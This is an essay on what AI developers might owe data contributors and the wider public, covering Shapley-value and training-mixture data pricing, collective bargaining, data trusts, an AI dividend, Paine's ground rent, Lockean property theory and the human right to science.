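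For *n* parties, *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) gives the general formula. If *V*(*S*) is what a group *S* can earn, party *i* receives

φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*V*(*S* with *i*) − *V*(*S*)],

where the sum runs over every group *S* that does not include *i*, and |*S*| is the number of parties in it. The first bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly that group has joined before *i*. The formula has four attractive properties. It distributes all the money, pays equal contributors equally, pays nothing to a party that never adds anything, and gives the same total whether one values two tasks together or separately.

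The earnings in this example are invented, and a real developer would have to define *V*. *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (2024) defines it separately for each generated picture. The method compares how likely the real model is to produce the picture with how likely hypothetical models trained on work by fewer artists would be to produce it. An artist gets a large share of the royalty if adding her work to the training data makes the picture much more likely for many combinations of the other artists.

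Calculating this exactly is impractical with many sources, because *n* sources can form 2ⁿ groups and each group needs its own trained model. For the 482,460 books in the Anthropic settlement, the number of groups has more than 145,000 digits. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* therefore uses 64 random orders and small stand-in models. This makes the sum manageable for a limited number of large sources, but the method still can't price each person's posts.

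A more serious difficulty is that the Shapley value depends heavily on how far one source can replace another. In a case with one developer and 99 datasets, if any one dataset would do the job as well as all of them, the developer gets 99% and the datasets share the remaining 1%. If the model is useless unless it has all 99, each of the 100 parties gets 1%, so the data receives 99% in total. The fairness axioms don't determine where real training data falls between these extremes, or whether a website with a million users counts as one party or a million.

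Kandpal and Raffel avoid these problems by pricing labour instead. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (2025) estimates what it would have cost to pay people to write the training data of 64 language models from scratch, and argues that this pay should be the largest cost of making a model. A rough calculation shows why it might be. The copyright scholar Matthew Sag cites a figure of 15 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models process) for the training data of Meta's Llama 3. That is about 11 trillion words, which would cost $110 billion at one cent each. But this approach measures how much work people did, and work can be worth much more or less than it cost. Nobody commissioned most of those words, and people usually wrote them for reasons that had nothing to do with AI.

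### Prices from the training recipe

Developers often say that valuing each piece of data would cost more than the data. In *How AI Companies Can Pay Fair Rates for the Content They Need*, Weyl and Castro Fernandez reply that companies already produce the necessary figures whenever they train a model.

Two sources of information can help estimate how much each type of data contributes to a model's value. The first is the data mixture, the proportions in which a developer blends different kinds of text. If developers give quality journalism more weight than social media comments, they presumably find it more useful, and the weights indicate by how much. The second is scaling laws, the measured relationships between a model's performance and the amount of data and computing power used to train it. Combined with economic theory, scaling laws give an estimate of how much of a model's total value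 comes from data. That amount can then be divided among the types of data according to the mixture.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the scaling laws imply that 1% more data would raise a model's earnings by 0.3%. Economists often use figures of this kind to divide a firm's output between labour and capital, and by the same reasoning data would get 30% of the earnings. If journalism made up a fifth of the training data, news organizations and reporters would share 6% of the earnings.

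This is much more practical than retraining a model billions of times. But scaling laws predict performance, and someone must still work out how performance turns into money. The mixture is also an imperfect guide to value, since a small archive of brilliant mathematical proofs may have a low weight just because it is small. And a company that had to pay according to its mixture would have a reason to change or misreport it, so outsiders would need to audit information that the company guards closely.

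RadicalxChange argues that a fair division needs only workable estimates for each kind of contributor, not an exact price for every item. That seems right, since songwriters receive royalties even though the formulas are approximate. An estimate by category doesn't settle how to divide the journalists' 6% among journalists, but an equal payment per article, like the one per book in *Bartz*, would be tolerable.

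### Bargaining as a group

Some developers already pay for data, but the money rarely reaches the people who made it. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) analysed 73 public deals and found that most of the value went to the companies that collect data, while documented royalties for creators rounded to zero. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) found that only seven of 24 major deals paid the original creators.

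Programmers answered each other's questions on Stack Overflow for free and built an archive of 83 million questions and answers. Its owner now licenses the archive to AI companies, and IEA's *The data licensing gold rush* reports revenue of $115 million for the year to March 2025. In 2024, Reddit disclosed $203 million in data licensing contracts for posts its users had written. ProMarket's *Content Licensing Agreements Will Concentrate Markets Without Standardized Access* (2025) notes that only the largest content owners can negotiate directly with AI companies. An independent journalist's work may be just as useful, but it is harder to track and license.

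Small contributors could get more by bargaining together. In the example of the two photo collections, suppose the owners agree to sell both or neither. That leaves two parties, the developer and the combined collection, and neither can earn anything without the other. The Shapley value gives each party 50, so each owner gets 25, up from 18.3. The owners gain because the developer can no longer buy from one without the other.

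In the United States, antitrust law may treat such an agreement as a cartel. RadicalxChange wants Congress to create an exception that would let groups of rights holders negotiate jointly with the big developers and go to binding arbitration if talks fail. Farmers have had a similar exception since 1922. In its legislative framework for AI, the Trump administration urges Congress to let rights holders band together. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) proposes trusted intermediaries that would represent guilds of information producers.

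Permission to bargain does little for people who have nothing to withhold. If training on lawfully obtained text is fair use, a developer can decline to negotiate with a writers' guild and buy one copy of each member's book. In *Copyright Law Wasn’t Built for the AI Era. We Need ‘Learnright.'*, Malone and Pasquale (2026) propose adding a new exclusive right to copyright law, so that companies would need a licence before a model could learn from a work. A clearinghouse could collect the fees, as ASCAP does for American songwriters. Sag thinks such a collective would fail because no technology can reliably trace which works influence which outputs. Without such tracing, a clearinghouse couldn't base royalties on each output, but it could still pay according to the training mixture or equally per work.

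### A public trust or an equal dividend

In *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023) propose that the public bargain with developers through a national data trust, set up by a country with a large AI industry, such as the United States or Britain. The trust would collect text and images from the internet, along with workers' ratings of models' answers, and license this data to commercial developers for a percentage of their revenue. A board of trustees representing a wide range of the public would run the trust and report to the legislature. Developers would have to let the trust verify that they used only its data.

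The royalties would go into funds for the people and institutions that keep the internet useful. Money from an image model might pay for grants to artists, much as Canada distributes a levy on blank recording media to its musicians. Because the royalty is a share of revenue, the funds would grow as models took over more paid work. The trust could also attach conditions to its licences, such as regular audits and limits on who can use a model. None of the other data proposals offers the public any control over safety. The trust would have this control only if developers could not get equivalent data elsewhere, and they already hold copies of most of what it would collect.

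*The AI Dividend*, by Barath Raghavan and Bruce Schneier in Schneier on Security, proposes a simpler scheme. Large companies would pay $0.001 for each word their models generate, with similar fees for images, and every few months the government would divide the money equally among all US residents. In return, the companies would get a licence to train on public data. Raghavan and Schneier reject paying people according to their contribution because tracing contributions would be difficult and invasive, and because people paid by the word would fill the internet with worthless text, possibly written by AI.

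They expected a couple of hundred dollars per person each year. At their rate, a $200 payment requires 200,000 generated words per resident each year, or about 550 a day. The fee far exceeded the price of the product. In March 2023, according to Chan and colleagues, developers using ChatGPT's programming interface paid about $2 for 750,000 words, and the dividend would have added $750. A percentage of revenue, like the trust's royalty, avoids this problem because it rises and falls with what customers pay.

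Customers would probably bear part of the cost under any of these schemes. An analysis for the European Parliament (2025) favoured statutory licensing, under which the law permits the use of works in return for a set payment, but found that users rather than AI companies would end up paying most of the royalties.

The dividend's payments also don't match its justification. Raghavan and Schneier tell readers they deserve profits "for your data", but an American who has never posted anything online would get the same payment as an American novelist, and a Nigerian novelist would get nothing. They suggest that other countries could charge their own fees on AI used within their borders. Poor countries use less AI, so their citizens would receive less for data that may have been equally useful. Equal payment to residents may be good policy, but it needs a justification other than the data they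 contributed.

### If people gave it away

A developer can reply that most of this material was free to read on the open web. Spiekermann (2020), in *Big data justice*, answers that the people who posted it could not have anticipated that companies would train AI on it. Macpherson and Tumadóttir (2026), in *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use*, describe the old web as an exchange in which creators and publishers supplied content and platforms sent back acknowledgement and visitors. A chatbot that answers a user's question directly gives creators and publishers neither.

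Developers don't owe people something merely because those people didn't expect their data to be used for training. If you give a stranger directions and he opens a profitable shop at the end of the road, he owes you nothing, even if you had no idea what he was planning. The argument from a broken exchange is stronger, but it helps people who expected something in return, such as a newspaper that depended on advertising, more than people who posted jokes for their friends. It also weakens with time, since by 2026 anyone who posts in public can guess that a model may learn from the post.

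Training also does not use up the data. A thousand companies can train on the same essay, and its author still has it. An article in Lawfare argues that society must eventually be free to use ideas, because new ideas build on old ones. On this view, whether developers should pay authors depends on whether payment would lead to more ideas in the long run.

Copying an essay may ruin the market for the next one even if it leaves the original intact. Chan and colleagues point out that people who would once have hired an artist can use an image model that learned from artists' work. Stack Overflow's users asked more than 200,000 questions a month in 2014 but only 2,640 in January 2026, according to IEA, now that programmers can ask a chatbot. A new competitor doesn't normally wrong the businesses it ruins, but AI developers differ from most competitors because they built their products from the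 work of the people they compete with. Spiekermann adds that free use of data increases inequality, because the public supplies the data and the companies keep the profits. He proposes a progressive tax on data use, with higher rates for heavier users.

If the only reason to pay is to encourage more good writing, developers owe nothing for what people have already written, because paying them now can't improve it. A claim to past earnings therefore has to rest on fairness.

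### If each share is tiny

Sag also argues that one work adds almost nothing to a corpus of trillions of tokens. He estimates that the New York Times would need about 316,000 years to produce Llama 3's training data. Chan and colleagues agree that an individual who threatened to withhold her data would have no bargaining power.

But the two photo collections show why a small loss from removing one contributor doesn't mean that contributors as a group deserve little. A small fraction of an enormous total can also be a meaningful sum. Suppose a company worth $1.4 trillion trained on 11 trillion words, and a third of its value belongs to the people who wrote them, in equal shares per word. Each word is worth about 4.2 cents. A 100,000-word book would bring its author roughly $4,200, more than the *Bartz* settlement pays, and a 50-word review would bring about $2. Finding and paying the reviewer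 might well cost more than that, so for small contributors a common fund makes more sense than individual cheques.

### If models stop needing us

Chan and colleagues recognized in 2023 that text written by models might replace human text and so remove the trust's bargaining power. Raghavan and Schneier replied the same year that synthetic text would be very expensive and would almost certainly make models worse. That was too confident, because developers now use model-written text extensively. They also train models by trial and error on problems whose answers a computer can check.

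Much synthetic text is derived from human text. The synthetic text in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) consists of educational web pages that a model has rewritten as maths exercises, FAQs, tables and tutorials. Whoever wrote the original page contributed to the rewritten one too. A model that learns by trial and error also usually starts from one that learned language from human writing.

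Synthetic data weakens contributors' bargaining position, since a developer that needs no new writing can ignore a strike by writers. But it doesn't erase what they have already contributed. A founder who leaves a company keeps her shares even if the company no longer needs her, and the memo's author had reason to propose equity for workers whom AI would make obsolete. Dilution is a harder problem, because after several generations of models learning from earlier models and from their own experiments, it is difficult to say how much of the latest model's earnings are due to any one person's old blog.

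### People with nothing in the training data

The farmer has never posted anything. She might appear in an aid worker's photograph or as a dot in a satellite image, but this would be worth almost nothing by any of the measures above, and the photographer would probably have the better claim to it. Her neighbour, who has contributed nothing, has no claim, and neither have infants or people whose language is rarely written. Claims based on supplying data are therefore weakest in places with little internet access, where extra money would often do the most good.

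It favours people who wrote a lot, and especially those who wrote what paying customers want. Text that helps a model draft contracts for banks raises earnings more than text that helps it explain crop diseases in a language few subscribers use. At four cents a word, a blogger who has published two million words would get $80,000. Publishers and platforms that own large archives would get far more, unless the law directed the money to individual creators.

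A developer could also pay off this debt without doing anything for the public at large. If it licensed every word from willing sellers at a fair price, it would owe the farmer nothing for data and would have no duty on this ground to make its models safer.

Part of what models learn has no living author to pay. An agronomist who wrote a manual on growing maize might get a few thousand dollars for it, but nobody can name the farmers who bred the plant over thousands of years and worked out much of what the manual teaches.

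## Claims from humanity's shared knowledge, and the developers' property rights

Like the manual on growing maize, frontier AI depends on the work of many people whom no royalty scheme can pay. Gottfried Leibniz and George Boole worked out a logic of ones and zeros long before electronic computers existed, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh describe the AI revolution as in many respects the physical form of such ideas. They call the inherited stock of theories, methods and data the "global tree of knowledge", and argue that companies that profit from it owe everyone a share of the benefits. If they are right, the farmer may have a claim even if no model was trained on anything she wrote.

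### A debt to science and a debt to today's contributors

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue for the debt in two ways. First, they treat science as a joint undertaking that has run for centuries. Francis Bacon described its purpose in 1605 as "the relief of man's estate". The sociologist Robert Merton later identified a norm among scientists, which he called communalism, that anyone who draws on the common pool of knowledge should add to it. On this argument, developers should add to the pool because they draw on it.

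Scientists usually do this by publishing. But publishing an AI method may help people who want to do harm, and even where it is safe, the two philosophers doubt that it is enough. They suggest that developers also reinvest some of their returns in the education and health of the people who will keep the undertaking going. Researchers use the term "lost Einsteins" for the many children who would have made important inventions if they had had the means.

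The farmer's daughter may be one, but a developer owes this debt to an undertaking, not to her. The duty is imperfect, meaning the developer has some choice in how to meet it, so it could pay for laboratories in Nairobi even if the farmer gained nothing from them.

The developers' debt to science also limits the risks they may take. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh say that those who use the common stock of knowledge should not damage it. Someone who inherits a library on the understanding that she will pass it on may not gamble with it. A company that takes a real chance of ending the human race is gambling with all of science, which is a worse breach than failing to share its profits.

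Their other argument concerns people alive now. An AI breakthrough depends on educated workers, universities, power grids and world trade, and they argue that everyone who helps to sustain these, even indirectly, should get something in return. Their examples include miners, teachers, transport workers and taxpayers. The argument rests on the philosopher John Broome's principle that weak claims should be satisfied less than strong ones, but still to some degree.

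An obvious objection is that these people have already been paid. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that it is far from clear that their wages were fair. Often they weren't, but an underpaid miner's complaint is mainly against his employer and the companies that buy its ore. He needs better pay, and an equal dividend for all humanity would give him no more than it gives a banker.

The claim that everyone contributes is also doubtful. The two philosophers raise the cases of fishers, farmers, young children and people on remote islands. They give the practical answer that nobody can trace who contributed what, so it is best to make sure the benefits reach everyone. That is a sensible way to run a scheme but an odd basis for a moral claim, because someone who has contributed nothing would collect only because checking on him costs more than paying him.

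A more ambitious answer is that some of what goes into AI belonged to everyone in the first place.

### Paine's ground rent

In *Agrarian Justice*, written in the winter of 1795–96, the revolutionary pamphleteer Thomas Paine claimed that the uncultivated earth was the common property of the human race. When people began to farm it, nobody could separate the improvements from the soil, so the improvers came to own both. Paine thought they were entitled only to the improvements, and that every owner of cultivated land therefore owed the community a "ground-rent" for the land itself.

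Paine estimated that private property in England was worth about £1.3 billion, and that roughly a thirtieth of it passed to new owners each year through deaths. He proposed to take a tenth of each estate, and about twice that when the property went to distant relatives or strangers. This would raise some £5.7 million a year, enough to give everyone £15 at the age of 21 and £10 a year from 50. Rich people would qualify too, because Paine saw the payments as compensation for a lost inheritance and not as poor relief.

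The farmer and her neighbour would both have a claim like this, since an heir need not have worked for the estate. But using knowledge, unlike fencing off land, doesn't stop anyone else from using it. Everyone still has Boole's algebra when OpenAI uses it, so there is no loss to compensate. Ground rent suits the copper, water and electricity that data centres consume much better than it suits mathematics, but those inputs account for only part of a model's value.

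Catholic social teaching contains a related idea, that God meant the goods of the earth for everyone and that private property is legitimate only if it serves that purpose. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite Pope Leo XIV alongside Paine to support common ownership of natural resources. Leo devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), to protecting the human person in the age of AI, according to Newsweek's *Pope Leo's Lent warning cites landmark AI teaching* (November 2026).

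The Catholic tradition extends to knowledge more easily than Paine's reasoning about land does. Paine argued partly from the fact that no one made the earth, which isn't true of knowledge such as calculus. A Catholic can answer that human intelligence is also a gift from God, and that whoever holds its products holds them partly on behalf of others, but an atheist would need a different argument for that conclusion.

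When Paine extended his levy from land to other kinds of wealth, he argued that a man alone on an island, or even a continent, cannot become rich. Whatever people accumulate beyond what their own hands produce, he reasoned, comes from living in society, so they owe part of it back. Paine acknowledged that this principle was different from ground rent. It does not require anyone to have lost anything, and it became the basis of the modern argument.

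### How much of an income is inherited

Herbert Simon, a Nobel-winning economist and one of the founders of AI research, tried to quantify Paine's second principle. In *UBI and Flat Tax*, he compared incomes in the richest and poorest countries. People in poor countries are not much lazier, so he attributed the difference to resources, and above all to "social capital", by which he meant mostly stored knowledge, including the skills of organizing and governing. He found it hard to believe that social capital produced less than about 90% of income in a country like the United States.

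Simon thought one could argue on moral grounds for a flat income tax of 90%, but he settled for 70%. Half the revenue would pay for all existing government programmes, and the rest would give every inhabitant about $8,000 a year. Taxpayers would keep 30% of their incomes, or three times what he guessed they had really earned. The philosopher Philippe Van Parijs, whose proposal for a universal basic income Simon was discussing, welcomed the idea. He wrote in *Philippe Van Parijs Replies* that shared ownership of society's resources might justify a basic income more directly than his own theory of freedom did.

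In *The Rich Are Hogging Our Common Inheritance*, Alperovitz and Daly (2008) cited similar figures from other economists. Robert Solow calculated in 1957 that nearly 90% of American productivity growth between 1909 and 1949 came from "technical change in the broadest sense". William Baumol attributed nearly 90% of current output to innovation since 1870. Output per hour had grown about fifteenfold since then, too much to be explained by people becoming cleverer or working harder. Alperovitz and Daly concluded that most of today's wealth is an unearned gift from the past and that everyone should benefit from it.

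The economists' figures don't quite measure what this argument needs. Solow's 90% is the growth left over after accounting for extra labour and capital, so it includes the results of research that companies paid for as well as knowledge inherited free from earlier generations. More seriously, the share of an income that would vanish without inherited knowledge is not the same as the share that belongs to society. John Locke, defending private property about a century before Paine, reckoned that labour accounts for at least nine-tenths of the value of the useful products of the earth. Simon credits nine-tenths of income to society, and the two shares add up to far more than the whole.

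The example of the photo collections had the same problem. Suppose an American earns 100 with the help of inherited knowledge and would earn 10 without it. Removing the knowledge lowers income by 90, but removing the worker lowers it by 100, because knowledge earns nothing without a worker. The Shapley value averages what each adds when it joins first and when it joins second, which gives the worker (10 + 100)/2 = 55 and the knowledge (0 + 90)/2 = 45. So even if Simon's comparison is exactly right, one respectable way of dividing the income halves society's share, from 90 to 45.

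It is also not obvious who should collect the 45. Watson (2009), reviewing Alperovitz and Daly's book *Unjust Deserts*, objected that if past society produced today's profits, then past society has the claim, and its members are dead. People alive today did no more to invent the steam engine than Warren Buffett did. This objection works well against the idea that society *earned* its share, but less well against the idea that society inherited it, since heirs never earn what they inherit. If neither Buffett nor the farmer did anything to deserve the knowledge of past centuries, neither has a better claim to it than the other.

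But an equal claim to use something is weaker than a claim to a share of what others make with it. For example, two sisters who inherit a recipe may both cook from it, but if only one of them opens a restaurant, the other doesn't own half the restaurant.

### Who owns a pattern

AI companies also use data, which is newer than shared knowledge such as calculus and easier to keep from others. In *Data as Collectively Generated Patterns*, the philosopher Mathias Risse (2021) reviews the analogies people use when they argue about who should own data, including oil, intellectual property, salvage and labour. He prefers to think of data as patterns that people generate together. One woman's phone records are worth little and also reveal things about her friends, but a million people's records show how a disease spreads or when a city will run short of power.

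On this view, royalties for individual data producers divide up something that is not the sum of individual contributions. In a later chapter, *Data as Social Facts* (2023), Risse argues that the collective should own such patterns, building on the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius's writing about the sea. Grotius held that nobody could own the high seas, because nobody could occupy them and one ship's passage did not prevent another's.

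If these patterns are like Grotius's open sea, developers such as OpenAI may use them too. Grotius's sailors owed the rest of mankind no toll, but they could not close the sea to others. His argument therefore supports a complaint against a company that gathers patterns from millions of people and then lets nobody else study them, but it gives less support to a demand for money. If people do own the patterns collectively, somebody must still work out which people. That is easier for a city's traffic data, which its residents generate, than for the patterns in written English, which come from several countries and many generations.

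Crowcroft, Sofia and colleagues (2025), in *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?*, also put access first. They expect shortages of energy and network capacity to make companies ration AI, and argue that companies should not reserve it for paying customers, because the public's knowledge made it possible. They point out that patents and copyrights expire, after which the inventions and books belong to everyone, and that public libraries lend books to people who can't afford them.

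Libraries are an imperfect comparison because taxpayers fund them and lending a book again costs almost nothing, whereas every answer from an AI model uses electricity. Patents are a better one. An inventor gets about 20 years of exclusive use in return for publishing how the invention works. A developer that keeps its model secret gets exclusive use with no end date and without publishing how the model works. If the public's knowledge made the model possible, the public can reasonably ask the developer to release it by a deadline, unless release would be dangerous.

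### The case for the developers

Defences of a developer's ownership usually start from Locke's theory of property. In this theory, each person owns herself and her labour. When she mixes that labour with something nobody owns, the result is hers, provided that "enough, and as good" remains for others. Later writers call this condition the Lockean proviso.

An AI model fits the theory better than a field does, because the field existed before anyone ploughed it. Engineers sold their labour to the company at a price they accepted, and investors paid for the chips and electricity. The company combined these with mathematics that anyone may use, which left no less of it for everyone else. On this account, nobody is still owed anything except the people whose work the company took without permission.

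Nozick's version of the proviso forbids acquisitions that leave other people worse off than they would have been if the thing had stayed free for all to use. A man who takes the only water hole in a desert violates it. A medical researcher who makes a new drug from plentiful ingredients does not, even if he sells it only on his own terms, because without him the patients would have had no drug. By the same reasoning, the Chamberlens did the women of London no injustice by hiding their forceps.

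Applied to AI, this means that the farmer has no complaint merely because a developer won't serve her, since she is where she would have been if nobody had built the model. She does have a complaint if the model makes her worse off, and the chance that it will kill her counts towards that. Even the libertarian theory therefore protects her from loss, though it doesn't give her a share of the gains. Paine demanded a similar minimum when he wrote that civilization should leave nobody worse off than people had been before it.

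The developers' investors also took a risk. Suppose investors put $1 billion into each of ten companies and nine fail. The tenth must return $10 billion for the investors as a group to break even, though that tenfold return looks like a windfall to anyone who ignores the other nine. If the law took most of these returns, fewer people would fund the next attempt, and the farmer's clinic might wait longer for a useful tool.

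This is a good reason for large rewards, but only as large as was needed to persuade people to invest. The farmer can also reply that if bearing a risk earns a reward, she should earn one too, because her risk is worse than the investors' and she never chose it.

Defenders of the developers can add that everyone inherited the same knowledge. Thousands of firms could have read the same papers and copied the same web pages, but few built a frontier model. If two farmers get the same rain and only one brings in a crop, the rain doesn't explain the difference. Perhaps the successful farmer deserves the credit, and so does the successful developer.

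Shared knowledge does explain why an invention is possible at all, though. Dollars & Sense's *Unjust Deserts* (2009), a review of Alperovitz and Daly's book, gives examples of people who reached the same idea independently. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus. Darwin had held back his theory of evolution for 20 years when a manuscript from Alfred Russel Wallace prompted him to publish. In such cases, the winner's own contribution is the time by which he beat the runner-up. If a drug is worth $10 billion a year to patients and a rival would have found it a year later, the first company brought them roughly $10 billion, however much its patent earns.

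Nozick partly accepts this. He saw that a patent can wrong someone who would have invented the same thing independently, and thought a time limit on patents might approximate how long independent invention would have taken. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI all built frontier models within a few years of one another, which suggests that the limit for any one of them should be short. But competitors are often close behind only because they also hope to profit from being first, and they might not have tried if nobody could.

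Two computer scientists from Stanford had roughly the same inheritance, but not everyone did. The farmer was legally free to read the papers too, but she had no internet connection and nobody had taught her the mathematics. Simon made a similar point about societies, where social practices commonly give some members better access to stored knowledge than others. We therefore can't infer anything about what the farmer deserves from her failure to build a language model.

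Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also answer libertarians who would say that none of this matters because ownership doesn't depend on desert. They argue that property is a relation with other people, so when a company acquires exclusive rights over a model, eight billion people acquire a duty to leave it alone. Everyone already has an obvious duty to leave the engineers' bodies alone, but it is much harder to see how one company's work, done without asking anyone, could impose this further duty on everyone, especially on people who already had claims of their own. Developers still have some rights, since anybody who stole a model would clearly wrong the people who built it, but protection from theft falls well short of a right to keep all the money the model earns.

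### Benefits that nobody asked for

Whether using inherited knowledge creates a debt depends largely on the principle of fair play, which the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart stated in 1955 and Rawls developed. Under this principle, when people take on the burdens of a joint project, those who benefit from it owe a fair contribution. For example, a passenger who never buys a ticket wrongs the passengers who do, even if the train would have run anyway.

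Nozick argued against the principle with an example. Your neighbours set up a public address system and take turns running it for a day, playing records and telling stories. You have sometimes enjoyed listening from your window. One morning they tell you that it is your turn. Nozick thinks you needn't give up your day, because people can't give you something you didn't ask for and then demand payment. He compares them to someone who throws books into your house and sends you a bill.

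If he is right, a developer doesn't owe Leibniz's heirs anything just because it was founded in a world that already had binary arithmetic. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that the developer is different from the person at the window. It uses public knowledge on an industrial scale to train a model and turns that knowledge into commercial value. A closer comparison would be a neighbour who records every broadcast and sells the recordings. Most people would expect him to take his turn at the microphone, or at least to help pay for it.

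The reply succeeds against Nozick, but it doesn't establish how much the developer owes. A novelist from abroad might spend ten years reading in a free public library and then write a bestseller. She used the library deliberately and made money from it, and she never paid the taxes that support it. Yet the library's only condition was that she return the books. So active use can create a debt, but its size depends partly on the terms on which others offered the benefit.

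Merton described the norms of science, under which scientists who use others' results should give credit and publish their own. Many programmers publish code under licences that require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source code. Neither practice requires successful users to pay humanity a dividend.

Some developers don't meet even these modest terms. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, training data and training method from its technical report, citing both competition and safety. Safety can be a good reason to withhold such details, but communalism rules out competition as a reason, and a company that has used other people's work for free is in a poor position to give that reason.

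Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also consider the objection that developers owe nothing for benefiting from a scientific tradition because nobody chooses to be born into a world that has one. Philosophers have long doubted, on similar grounds, that people born in a country must obey its laws. But those doubts are about what can be enforced, and people can owe more than that in fairness. A company also chooses to sell what its engineer builds using arithmetic, even though she didn't choose to learn it at school.

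### Why AI companies and not bakeries

A baker also depends on earlier generations, who discovered yeast and invented ovens and bookkeeping. Watson points out that every human venture, including philosophy, religion and art, builds on earlier work. If using inherited knowledge puts OpenAI in debt, it seems to put everyone else in debt too.

Paine's levy applied to every estate, and Simon's tax to every income. On their view, a rich developer owes a lot because it is rich, and a property company of the same size would owe much the same. That position is coherent, but it supports general taxation rather than a special claim on AI developers.

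A developer can keep more of the value of inherited knowledge than a baker can. Every baker can use yeast, so competition passes most of the benefit to customers as cheap bread, and the baker earns an ordinary living. The same would happen in AI if competition lowered prices to the cost of providing the service plus a fair return on the risk. A company can keep the value of common knowledge only when something holds rivals back, such as a secret method, a patent or control of scarce chips. The public's claim is therefore strongest against profits that exceed a fair return, and a developer that earned no such profits would owe little on this ground.

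That still allows extensive private ownership. Paine defended the owner's right to the improvement as firmly as the public's right to the rent, and he didn't blame present owners for a system they had inherited. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, who reject only *exclusive* benefit, would also let a developer own its model, charge for it and make its founders very rich. But showing that a company may not keep everything doesn't establish that it must pay more than it does now. The company might answer that it already gives something back through low prices and taxes, though most of those taxes go to governments that owe the farmer nothing.

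### A nation's inheritance or everyone's

Paine said his principle was general, but he proposed a separate fund for each nation. Alperovitz and Daly write about America's wealth and "our common past". Senator Bernie Sanders also appeals to collective knowledge in a bill.

One reason for a national share is that companies also inherit stable courts and good schools, which each country largely maintains for itself. Another is that American taxpayers paid for much of the early research on computers and the internet. But this gives them a claim as investors, based on their contribution, and doesn't make them the only heirs to the science that came before.

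That science came from many places. Decimal numerals reached Europe from India through the Arab world, and the word "algorithm" comes from the name of al-Khwarizmi, who worked in Baghdad. A dividend for American residents alone would leave out most of the descendants of the people who did the early work. But basing shares on descent would be absurd, since nobody thinks Greeks deserve a larger share because of Euclid's work.

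Simon set aside the question of justice between nations, but his own argument raises it. He estimated the size of the inheritance by comparing rich countries with poor ones, and he saw no moral basis for an absolute right to inherit resources along bloodlines. National borders seem to be no better a basis. If an American's income is mostly the product of knowledge she did nothing to create, her citizenship is a weak reason for her to have that income while a farmer in a poor country goes without.

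Simon observed that rich countries can help poor ones at relatively low cost by exporting knowledge instead of tangible goods. This is still true of much of AI. A developer could let the agriculture ministry in the farmer's country use a model that identifies maize diseases from photographs, and the developer's other customers would lose almost nothing.

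## Claims from need, fairness and human rights

If the farmer's family will go hungry without her maize crop, that alone may give her a claim to the help of a model that identifies maize diseases. She may also have a claim because she was born somewhere poor, or because the rules of world trade work against her. None of these claims depends on who invented algebra or on what she has contributed, so her neighbour, who has contributed nothing, can appeal to the same facts.

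### The right to share in science

The UN General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948. Article 27, reproduced in Utrecht University's *Article 27*, gives everyone the right "to share in scientific advancement and its benefits". According to Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, Latin American delegates championed this right because they thought countries could not develop without access to science. The article's second paragraph protects authors' moral and material interests in what they produce, so the right has always been compatible with rewarding inventors.

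The United Nations' *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* (1966), unlike the Declaration, is a treaty. In Article 15, member states recognize everyone's right to enjoy "the benefits of scientific progress and its applications". Each state must work towards this "to the maximum of its available resources", alone and through international assistance.

Applied to AI, the argument assumes that everyone has a right to the food, health care and schooling needed for a minimally decent life. Some people cannot get these things without a particular technology. Whoever has a duty to meet the right must therefore make the technology available, even if its owner would prefer to keep it exclusive.

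The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, the treaty's official interpreter, takes a similar view. Its *General comment No. 25* (2020) asks states to give everyone equal access to the applications of science, particularly where people need them to enjoy other rights, and to share the benefits with developing countries and people living in poverty. The committee accepts that companies do much of the world's research and that patents encourage it. But it calls intellectual property a "social product" and says that states must stop unreasonable prices from keeping medicines, seeds and schoolbooks from people who need them. One method is a compulsory licence, which lets other firms make a patented drug without the owner's permission. That would do little for the farmer, because her government cannot license a model that the developer keeps secret.

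The right to science also applies to safety. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights interprets it as including a right to take part in decisions about the direction of science and to have information about its risks. In controversial cases, the committee wants the public to deliberate about whether a risk is acceptable. It considers harm unacceptable if it threatens human life or is imposed without properly considering the rights of those affected. This interpretation goes further than the Central Claim, which covers only material benefit. But the committee's comments interpret the treaty and do not bind states as the treaty does.

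### When a right requires a particular technology

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh describe two tests for when people have a claim to a technology. The strict test requires that the technology be the only way to secure a right, as when a single drug can stop an epidemic. They doubt that most uses of AI meet this test yet, though forecasts of extreme weather might. The looser test is met if the technology is the best feasible way to secure the right. Their example is mobile phones in poor countries, which have helped people earn a living and get medical information without the conditions and delays that come with foreign aid.

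Suppose the farmer's son has a fever, and the nearest doctor is two days' walk away. A health worker with a phone could use a model to tell pneumonia from a cold. The model fails the strict test because a nurse could do this as well or better, but no nurse is coming. The boy has a claim to a diagnosis, and it becomes a claim to the model's help if that is the best help anyone will actually provide.

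The looser test seems right, but it makes the claim depend on what else is available. If the government sends a nurse, the developer no longer owes the boy a diagnosis. If clean water would save more children than phone diagnosis for the same money, the village's need for health is a reason to dig wells instead. A developer is a poor judge of this because it has an interest in concluding that poor people need its product. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights says that peasants have a right to choose which farming technologies suit them, so the farmer may also turn down the maize model.

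Rights entitle people to different things as technology changes. Nobody had a right to a CT scan in 1950, because there were no scanners. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh point out that AI could raise the minimum level of health and education that people are entitled to.

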